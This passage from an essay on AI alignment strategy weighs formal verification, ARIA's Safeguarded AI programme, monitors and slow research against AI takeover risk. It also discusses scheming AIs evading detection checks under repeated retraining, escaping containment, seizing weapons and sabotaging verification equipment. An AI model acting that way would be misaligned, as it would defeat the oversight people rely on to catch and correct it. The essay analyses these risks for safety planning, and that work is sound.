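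The size of network that researchers can verify depends on what they want to prove. The 8,300-parameter transformers give some idea of the scale possible when proving accuracy across all inputs. Researchers can verify much larger networks for local robustness, which means that small changes to a particular input won't change the answer. An unsigned reference page, Delegation Risk Framework's *Formal Verification Limits for AI Systems*, puts the limit at about one million neurons in specialised cases, but this figure needs better support. Local robustness is a much weaker guarantee, because a network that mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign can still be robust if it makes the same mistake after a few pixels change.

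Developers could extract what a network has learned into an ordinary program and prove things about that program instead of verifying the whole network. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists this as a research priority, but notes that it would capture only some of the network's abilities. Similarly, a physicist can write down how to steer a rocket but not how they recognise their mother.

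### Proofs about an incomplete world

Even if researchers could verify a very large network, they would still need a good description of its surroundings. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that physics, chemistry and biology are far from having complete sets of symbolic rules. Even with such rules, it would be hard to get models and measurements accurate enough to prove strong guarantees about an AI in the real world. Engineers have understood these limits for decades, and Dickson is puzzled that leading advocates of verification have mostly dismissed them.

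Biology may be the hardest case for formal guarantees. Zac Hatfield-Dodds's *Formal Verification is Overrated* compares what some proposals require to a thousand years of progress in microbiology. By his account, scientists don't know what about 40% of human RNA does. They would need to know much more to prove that a new molecule couldn't harm anyone.

Dalrymple and colleagues have several replies. One is that the world model should include its own uncertainty, so that a poor model leads to a weaker guarantee rather than a false one. But the reservoir example shows that even a little uncertainty can leave no useful guarantee.

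They also argue that an AI has to predict the world very well to carry out a complicated and dangerous plan. If an AI can do that, it should also be possible to build an accurate enough world model. But the AI only needs to predict what will happen if it follows its own plan, while the world model has to cover everything the AI might do. The AI's knowledge might also be in a form that people can't read or check.

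Finally, they point out that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a formal model at least makes them explicit. They are right, and this is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but doing so doesn't help with the ones nobody thought of. The engineers might prove that the network will always run the pump correctly, then connect it to an email account so that it can report faults. If the world model leaves out email, the proof doesn't cover what the network might persuade the maintenance staff to do.

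### Where narrow guarantees help

Advocates can accept much of this and still want proofs for systems whose surroundings people can describe well. Engineers routinely write safety specifications for automatic controllers, for example to prove that a robot will avoid collisions or a drone will stay within a safe region. Proofs about ordinary software are easier, because a program already has an exact description.

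Nora Ammann's *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (2026) describes an American military research programme that ran from 2012 to 2017. The programme produced verified flight-control software, including for a manned helicopter, that expert attackers couldn't break. Verified software could also help contain AI. If developers prove that the only way out of a test environment is through an approved channel, the proof holds regardless of the AI's capabilities or goals, as long as the hardware works as described and nobody gives the AI another way out. The ten worried employees in Shlegeris's scenario probably couldn't build such a container, but they might be able to install one that somebody else had built.

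Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports verified software, but doesn't consider it a substitute for AI safety work. He also thinks developing AI only to produce verified tools, instead of generally capable AI, would be uncompetitive. A container can stop an AI from escaping, but can't show whether the AI gives honest advice. If people act on that advice, the AI affects the world through the approved channel.

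### What became of Safeguarded AI

ARIA, the British research agency, created a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI to demonstrate formal guarantees in practice. Dalrymple led it when it began in 2024. ARIA planned to use advanced AI in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials, with mathematical guarantees of safety. It hoped this would persuade other countries that powerful AI should operate only through a verified "gatekeeper".

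ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists 22 theory projects, including one led by Kosoy. Another nine teams worked on guarantees for safety-critical uses, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). ARIA also planned to give £18 million to a non-profit to develop the specialised AI the scheme needed.

In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the £18 million award. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every leading model over the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought AI companies would soon develop many of the necessary abilities anyway. He had also thought the agency would probably reject all the applicants.

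ARIA then dropped the planned second round of projects on physical systems. These projects were meant to show a much safer way to deploy AI than a general-purpose chatbot. According to ARIA, the plan had assumed that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, and rapid progress had proved this wrong. The remaining applications would concentrate on cybersecurity, where the need was most urgent.

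Ammann took over as director, and Dalrymple became a technical adviser. In *Safeguarded AI*, a new plan published in May 2026, Ammann explains that the £18 million went into tools that help AI agents produce and check proofs. She writes that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient. It is due to end in late 2027.

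The programme has funded a good deal of theory and software development, but much of its work on verified systems is still under way. One of the earlier teams interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of their work. Eight newer projects share £22 million to verify practical software and hardware. Their targets range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android phones. In the call for these projects, ARIA planned for teams to work in eight-week cycles and have independent attackers test the results of each cycle.

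ARIA's programme is government-funded and has no product to sell, yet it turned to quicker applications within about two years. Low-budget planners can fairly cite this as evidence that ambitious guarantees are too slow. But ARIA's stated reasons for the change were the speed of AI progress and the lack of international agreement. These reasons don't show that the mathematics had failed, and both would be weaker if AI development were delayed for a long time.

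The new plan also leaves more of the alignment problem to other people. Ammann lists as an open question whether the programme should assume that leading models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030. Her approach doesn't require blind trust in AI agents, but how much useful work it can get from them still depends on how aligned they are.

### Cheaper proofs

Formal verification used to require a lot of skilled labour because people had to find the proofs, even though a computer can easily check a finished one. According to Ammann, verifying seL4, the small core of an operating system, took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, or fewer than 350 lines per person per year.

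AI systems can now find many proofs themselves. Ammann cites a 2025 benchmark of more than 12,000 specifications, on which ordinary AI models wrote verified code for 82% of the tasks in one proof language, 44% in another and 27% in a third. In 2026, a team used general-purpose AI to convert zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The team proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original.

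Progress in pure mathematics has been even faster. In August 2026, OpenAI published ten new results on open problems, each with a proof in Lean. The company estimated that finding all ten solutions would cost roughly $2,000 at its normal prices, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*.

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that the average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, and that nearly all came from one AI agent responding to one prompt. The next day, the company withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised another fourteen. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*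 (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a version a computer could check.

The corrections show why machine checking is useful. Reviewers can miss a sign error, but Lean will reject a proof with an invalid step whether the author is a mathematician or a scheming AI. This avoids much of the difficulty of delegating slow research to AI systems, because people don't have to follow the whole argument. They still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means.

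OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and published fewer than one group of results for every ten problems. These results are less useful to safety engineers than to mathematicians, who can benefit from whichever problems the AI happens to solve. An engineer who needs to prove that a particular controller is safe can't use a proof about something else.

A better theorem prover also can't find a short proof if none exists, which may often be the case for noisy neural networks. Ammann hopes that AI can sometimes get around this by searching for a certificate, a compact mathematical object that is hard to find but fairly easy to check. In the reservoir example, the certificate is the rule that every hour ends with the water at or below 8 metres. For a power grid, an AI might find a far more complicated rule, which a small trusted program could then check.

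AI companies have their own reasons to get better at formal verification. Dalrymple told ARIA that a proof checker gives an AI feedback that is much harder to cheat than ordinary tests, because a program has to be right in every case to pass. Companies can use that feedback to train better models, so low-budget planners may get cheaper proofs without paying for the research.

### The specification problem

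Finding proofs faster doesn't make it much easier to decide what to prove. Suppose a verification project takes 27 person-years, with an invented split of 24 for finding proofs and 3 for writing the specification and checking the assumptions. If AI cuts the proof work to a hundredth, the total falls to 3.24 person-years, about an eighth of the original, and the specification and assumptions take up more than 90% of it. Ammann also expects trust to depend more and more on specifications and assumptions, and she wants tools that help people find the gaps in them.

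Even a simple specification can leave out something important. A program that returned every file unchanged would satisfy the theorem about zlib, because decompressing the file would still give back the original. The network in the reservoir example could meet its specification by emptying the reservoir and leaving a town without water. People would notice these gaps quickly, but they might miss one in a specification thousands of lines long.

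Specifying safety for a general assistant is much harder. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful can depend on almost anything about the person who follows it, so the world model would have to be extremely detailed. Developers could instead require the chatbot never to give advice it believes is harmful, but then they would need a reliable way to find out what it believes. People also disagree about what counts as harm and how much risk is acceptable, and a theorem prover can't resolve those disagreements.

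AI could help write specifications as well as proofs, for example by suggesting unusual cases that people have missed. But a proof checker such as Lean only checks whether a proof matches its specification. If an AI writes a subtly wrong specification and then proves that a system meets it, Lean will accept the proof, so someone still has to know what the specification should have been.

Formal guarantees therefore depend on other slow research. Gross and colleagues needed interpretability to shorten their proofs, and writing a specification for an AI that accepts correction would require conceptual research. Without that research, a developer could prove that an AI always shuts down on command and still miss the flaw that Soares and colleagues found.

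## Whether the hardest worlds are left without a plan

If alignment turns out to be easy, a developer may be safe without a perfect specification or a full explanation of its model. Slow research matters most where alignment is hard, but it can only help there if somebody is willing to wait for the results and pay to use them. Its value therefore depends on both the difficulty of alignment and the amount of political will:

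| | Low political will | High political will |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment is easy | Low-budget techniques could decide the outcome, if companies use them | Most careful approaches work, and slow research adds little |
| Alignment is hard | Low-budget techniques fail, and companies won't wait for anything better | Slow research could decide the outcome, if people started it early enough |

When alignment is easy and will is low, a simple monitor could prevent a disaster at a careless company, and a theory of goals would add nothing. If will is high instead, a long delay postpones the benefits of AI and makes people only a little safer, although they couldn't know this in advance.

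Supporters of slow research worry most about hard worlds, but if political will is low, their work may not help there either. A careless company won't rebuild its models around a theory that makes them ten times as expensive, and it won't wait years for theorists to finish. The work could still help if theorists find a method that costs almost nothing to apply, as Byrnes thought possible, or if researchers find evidence of danger alarming enough to raise political will.

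When alignment is hard and political will is high, people have time to use something better than low-budget techniques, but they may need a head start. In the earlier invented timetable, a hundred theorists needed 7.2 years. If a treaty delays powerful AI for ten years, the theorists can start when governments sign it. If the treaty collapses after five years, they need to have started more than two years before it was signed.

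### What a slow programme would have to achieve

Greenblatt's five plans, which range from international cooperation to almost no effort, offer a way to estimate how much this combination matters. A project's gain is the sum, over all five plans, of:

probability of the plan × risk of AI takeover under it × share of that risk removed

The table compares a low-budget monitor with a slow theoretical programme. The 7% and 75% are Greenblatt's figures. The others are invented, and those for Plans A and D are the same as in the earlier example.

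| Plan | Probability | Takeover risk | Points of overall risk | Share the monitor removes | Share the programme removes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 7% | 0.7 | 5% | 40% |
| B | 10% | 15% | 1.5 | 5% | 20% |
| C | 20% | 25% | 5.0 | 5% | 5% |
| D | 50% | 40% | 20.0 | 5% | 0% |
| E | 10% | 75% | 7.5 | 0% | 0% |

The monitor lowers the overall risk by 1.36 percentage points and the programme lowers it by 0.83. The programme is much better in Plans A and B, but those plans account for only 2.2 of the 34.7 points of risk.

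Small changes in the assumptions would close the gap. The programme would match the monitor if it also removed about 2.7% of the risk in Plan D, perhaps because an unfinished theory helped people recognise bad research by AIs. It would also match if Plan A had a 22% chance of happening instead of 10%, and Plan D were 12 percentage points less likely.

Raising the risk under Plan A from 7% to about 22% would also reach the break-even point. The two sides may disagree most about this risk. Greenblatt's 7% implies that a decade of careful work, much of it by AIs, would nearly always be enough. Kokotajlo puts the chance of a total catastrophe under the similar AI 2040 deal at roughly 15%, and he reports that people at MIRI expect it to fail. The harder someone thinks alignment is, the more they should value slow research, but only up to a point. If the risk under Plan A is 90% because the problem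 is hopeless, no research programme will remove 40% of that risk.

### Whether danger makes people cautious

The calculation so far assumes that political will has nothing to do with how hard alignment is. Suppose instead that 30% of worlds are hard, and that nearly all the risk under Plans A and B comes from those worlds. The overall chance of Plan A or B is still 20%, but it may be higher or lower in hard worlds than in easy ones:

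| Chance of Plan A or B in a hard world | Chance that alignment is hard and will is high | Programme's total gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, because hard worlds look easy | 3% | 0.54 points |
| 20%, the same as in easy worlds | 6% | 0.83 points |
| 40%, because warning signs alarm people | 12% | 1.41 points |

The monitor's gain changes much less than the programme's. The programme is therefore worth about as much as the monitor if warning signs make high political will twice as likely in hard worlds, but less than half as much if hard worlds look easy.

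The pauses of 2026 suggest that visible incidents make companies more cautious, at least for a few weeks. But the hardest worlds may produce fewer such incidents. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) warns that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until somebody builds very powerful AI. In that case, political will would stay low until it was too late to help.

People might not respond to clear warnings either. In their roadmap for AI 2040, Greenblatt and Larsen think a government could very plausibly fail to organise a slowdown even with good evidence that AIs were scheming. A company might repeatedly catch its AIs misbehaving and keep using them. Greenblatt and Larsen recommend keeping records that outsiders can check, because rival companies and countries might suspect that somebody had staged an incident. They also warn against automatically training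 a model not to repeat its misbehaviour, because this could make the model better at avoiding detection, and the developer might not get another warning.

Research on how to detect scheming and prove it to outsiders may be worth more than the calculation suggests, because it could raise political will in a hard world from low to high, giving slow research a chance. Much of this work is fairly cheap, and low-budget planners already support it.

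### What companies would do in a hard world

In its 2023 essay, Anthropic considers a range of scenarios. In the optimistic ones, existing techniques are largely enough to prevent a catastrophe. In the intermediate ones, a catastrophe is plausible, but a substantial scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic ones, nobody can control an AI that is broadly more capable than people, so nobody should build one.

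Anthropic concentrates on intermediate scenarios, where it thinks safety research can make the most difference. In a pessimistic scenario, it would collect as much evidence as possible that safety techniques couldn't prevent a catastrophe. It would then warn the world's institutions so that they could work together to prevent dangerous AI from being developed. In a "near-pessimistic" scenario, it might instead support a halt to AI progress while people focused on safety research.

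Slow research matters most in the near-pessimistic scenario, where alignment is possible but very hard. Anthropic's answer there is a halt during which researchers solve the problem, much as MIRI proposes, and they would be more likely to succeed if they had already started. If alignment is impossible, theorists can at best help to show that it is. In 2023 Anthropic also thought that success in interpretability seemed to offer its best chance in the harder intermediate scenarios, so it still hoped for more than quick fixes.

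An Anthropic employee who answered questions about *Anthropic's core views on AI safety* said that views inside the company varied widely, and that a one-in-three chance of the pessimistic scenario would be terrifying. In the LessWrong discussion of the essay, a reader argued that a chance of about a third was far too high for a company that was speeding AI up. The reader feared that Anthropic and OpenAI were speeding it up by racing each other. Anthropic's decision in 2026 to drop its pledge to pause strengthens this criticism, because a company that plans to warn of danger is more convincing if it has also said when it would stop.

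In Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025), Sam Bowman would leave slow theory aside because he thinks a definitive solution could easily take many years, and that competition and weak regulation won't give developers that long. He wants developers to build about half a dozen largely independent methods for detecting misalignment, and to keep retraining a model until none of these methods finds a problem. He expects this to work for AI about as capable as human experts if alignment is of intermediate difficulty.

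In a hard world, the same routine could falsely reassure the developer. Suppose every retrained model is still misaligned, and each has a 2% chance of passing all the checks. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one model passes is about 10% after five attempts and 64% after fifty. The developer would then deploy the model that passed.

Bowman recognises that repeated attempts select for models that can evade the checks. He thinks a developer with excellent versions of all the checks he lists could plausibly repeat the process thousands of times without weakening them much. With only two or three checks and some bad luck, a handful of attempts might be too many. If the attempts keep failing, he wants the developer to change plans. A company under commercial pressure would be tempted to try once more, so it would do better to set a limit before it starts.

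Bowman also expects the approach to start failing for AIs that reason much better than people. He hopes that by then developers will have AIs that can do much of the safety research. He accepts that aligning even a human-level AI might be enormously slow and expensive. In that case his approach would need high political will, because rivals and regulators would have to give developers the time.

Google DeepMind's approach has prompted a similar dispute. In an online discussion in 2026, a reader asked Rohin Shah whether he had a plan for misaligned superintelligence. Shah didn't think it made sense to have the kind of plan AI safety researchers usually mean. His own approach, which he didn't attribute to the company, was to forecast capabilities and risks some time ahead, work out how to deal with them, and repeat. He thought the defences in DeepMind's 2025 paper could extend to superintelligence,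 but he expected surprises. As he remembered it, the "novel risks from superintelligence" that the paper set aside were not about misalignment.

The reader wanted something more like a roadmap, listing the central technical problems and some plausible solutions to try, and offered to bet that projects such as the Apollo programme had one early on, even if many details later changed. Shah replied that DeepMind's paper was a roadmap by that standard. The reader still thought it left out the hardest part, and wanted Shah to tell DeepMind's leaders openly that they had no plan for misaligned superintelligence.

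Shah also rejected the idea that developers get only one try. At some point, their methods have to carry over from AIs that can't take over to AIs that can, without a safe way to test this first. But he thought that step was much smaller than the one from Gemini 3, a Google model released in 2025, to superintelligence. In an interview with Wiblin recorded in December 2025, he argued that catastrophic misalignment was plausible but unlikely. He expected people to see problems coming, and thought getting safety measures adopted inside a company would be harder than deciding which ones to develop.

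Shah's approach is reasonable if developers can see far enough ahead. If they can foresee a problem three years before it becomes dangerous, they have time to solve it if the research takes two years, but not if it takes ten. They would have to start the ten-year project before they knew whether they needed it. Shah doesn't think developers will usually have to do this, but low-budget planners need a reason to believe him before they drop all the projects that take that long.

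*A playbook for AI risk reduction focused on misaligned AI* defends planning without a complete roadmap. It describes four kinds of helpful work: alignment research, standards and monitoring, careful AI projects, and information security. It argues that working on these is about as much of a plan as people need for now. In July 2026, Astral Codex Ten argued that nobody had a plan for AI that lived up to expectations, and that reacting to events wouldn't be enough, because people would need to know what they were aiming for before they could react sensibly. A list of helpful projects is easier to defend as a plan where alignment is easy, because people can fill in the gaps as they go.

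### If a handoff looks too dangerous

Greenblatt and Larsen's roadmap is more specific about what a company could do if it didn't trust its AIs enough for a handoff. The company could stop making its AIs more capable, let its rivals overtake it, and spend everything it had on safety. It would then give its results to whichever company did carry out a handoff. Giving up its lead would also show governments that it took the danger seriously. But its rivals might use the results badly, and Greenblatt and Larsen doubt that the company's leaders would agree to this.

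Another possibility is to use AIs to help run human minds on computers. These minds could work as fast as AIs, and people wouldn't have to trust an AI's judgement on questions that are hard to check. Greenblatt and Larsen very tentatively estimate that this would take 3–5 years once fairly powerful AIs existed. It would need a huge amount of AI labour and possibly trillions of dollars. They think it would be very hard even if the US government secured a lead of 1–3 years, and almost hopeless for a company with a few months' lead.

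A government could also use AIs that it still controlled to gain a military advantage, then use that advantage to stop other countries from racing ahead. Greenblatt and Larsen think that building weapons is easier to check than safety research, so people might be able to have AIs do it without trusting the AIs' judgement. But misaligned AIs could cause a catastrophe if they seized the weapons, and the plan could also start a war. It works much better with a willing government and plenty of time.

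Less drastic measures could also gain some time. AIs could help by designing equipment to verify compliance with an agreement, looking for secret projects, or demonstrating dangerous capabilities to officials. A company could do some of this before it needed to decide about a handoff. It would have to be careful with AIs it didn't trust, since an AI trying to escape regulation could sabotage the verification equipment.

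The roadmap also covers what to do if its main methods fail. Greenblatt and Larsen plan to develop safety techniques by testing them repeatedly, partly on models built to resemble schemers. If the results don't carry over to real schemers, or if the tests take too long, the company would turn to methods it had good reason to trust without testing them on the exact problem. The most promising is to make sure that an AI can do dangerous reasoning only where people can read it.

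Keeping an AI's reasoning readable is mostly a low-budget technique. But if developers have already moved to AIs that reason in internal numbers, they would need another method they could trust in advance. Conceptual research and ambitious interpretability are two of the main ways to find one, so a company that had left out both would have few options. If its existing methods failed without anyone noticing, it also wouldn't know that it needed a new one.

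### Detecting the problem and stopping

Most of these plans are better at stopping AI development than at solving alignment. Anthropic would sound the alarm, Bowman would explain why alignment looks intractable, and MIRI would stop everyone from building smarter-than-human AI. Stopping is still a real plan for a hard world, because if nobody knows how to build a safe superintelligence, not building one is much better than trying.

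But a plan to stop depends on several steps succeeding. Suppose there is a 60% chance that developers detect the problem in time, a 40% chance that they then persuade their leaders and governments to stop, and a 50% chance that rivals then stop too. These numbers are invented, and the second and third assume that the earlier steps succeeded. The plan then works only 12% of the time. Even perfect detection would raise this only to 20%, because leaders, governments and rivals would still have to agree to stop.

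Detection is also likely to be hardest in the worlds where people most need it, because simple probes are most likely to miss a well-hidden goal. A developer that drops ambitious interpretability could end up unable to solve the problem or reliably detect it.

Stopping also leaves alignment unsolved. MIRI proposes a halt as a way to gain time, which someone would eventually have to use to solve the problem, or at least to make people much better able to solve it.

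### The case for diversifying

Michael Dickens wants several plans that don't all depend on the same conditions. He considered DeepMind's 2025 plan the best from any leading AI company, but listed eight conditions it needed and said there were many more. If each of the eight had a 90% chance of holding, independently of the others, there would be only a 43% chance that all of them held.

Several independent plans have the opposite effect. If three plans each have a 50% chance of working and their failures are unrelated, there is an 87.5% chance that at least one will work. DeepMind already has some of this breadth, since it tries both to align its models and to limit the damage if they are misaligned. Dickens wants more plans at every stage, including one for the case where AIs can't do alignment research safely.

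Adding more low-budget techniques may not broaden coverage much. In one LessWrong discussion, a participant guessed that a huge amount of ordinary safety research, done very well, could cut the risk of AI takeover from 50% to 5%. Another objected that the reduction couldn't be that large because the techniques were likely to succeed or fail together.

Suppose a company has three safeguards, each with a 20% chance of failing. If the failures are unrelated, all three fail only 0.8% of the time. But suppose there is a 15% chance that the world is hard, in which case all three fail together. The chance that all three fail is then about 15%, and a fourth safeguard of the same kind would barely lower it. A slow programme that worked in a fifth of those hard worlds would lower it by 3 percentage points, if people were patient enough to use it.

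One objection is that hard worlds may be hopeless. If the programme worked in only one hard world in fifty, it would lower the chance of failure by 0.3 percentage points, and the money might be better spent on making sure companies used the safeguards they already had. MIRI's retreat from technical research is some evidence for this view, but its leaders' decision depended partly on how much time they thought was left, and a long delay would add time. It is also hard to know whether the problem is hopeless or just neglected, because very few people have tried to solve it.

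A small budget can also achieve nothing if people divide it among too many programmes. Suppose a funder can pay for 40 researchers, and a programme needs at least 20 to make any progress. Four programmes of 10 people would all fail, while two of 20 might succeed. Dickens still wants detailed plans that follow one approach to the end, and somebody has to do enough work on each approach to find out whether it could succeed.

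This argument is stronger against some kinds of slow research than others. Conceptual research is cheap enough that a funder could support several approaches at once. Ambitious interpretability and formal guarantees for complicated systems need larger teams, so a funder with little money might have to choose between them. An international agreement to delay AI is even harder to carry out partially, because a country that stays out can keep building AI.

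No single organisation has to cover every possibility. Ten employees in a careless company should probably concentrate on measures that the company will use, since few other people can install them. University researchers and charities can work on theory without an AI company's permission. Low-budget planning becomes dangerous when funders and researchers outside the companies adopt the same assumptions, because then nobody prepares for a world where those assumptions are wrong. Funders could look for this gap by asking each company what research it would want already finished if its models kept failing their checks, and then finding out whether anyone has started it.
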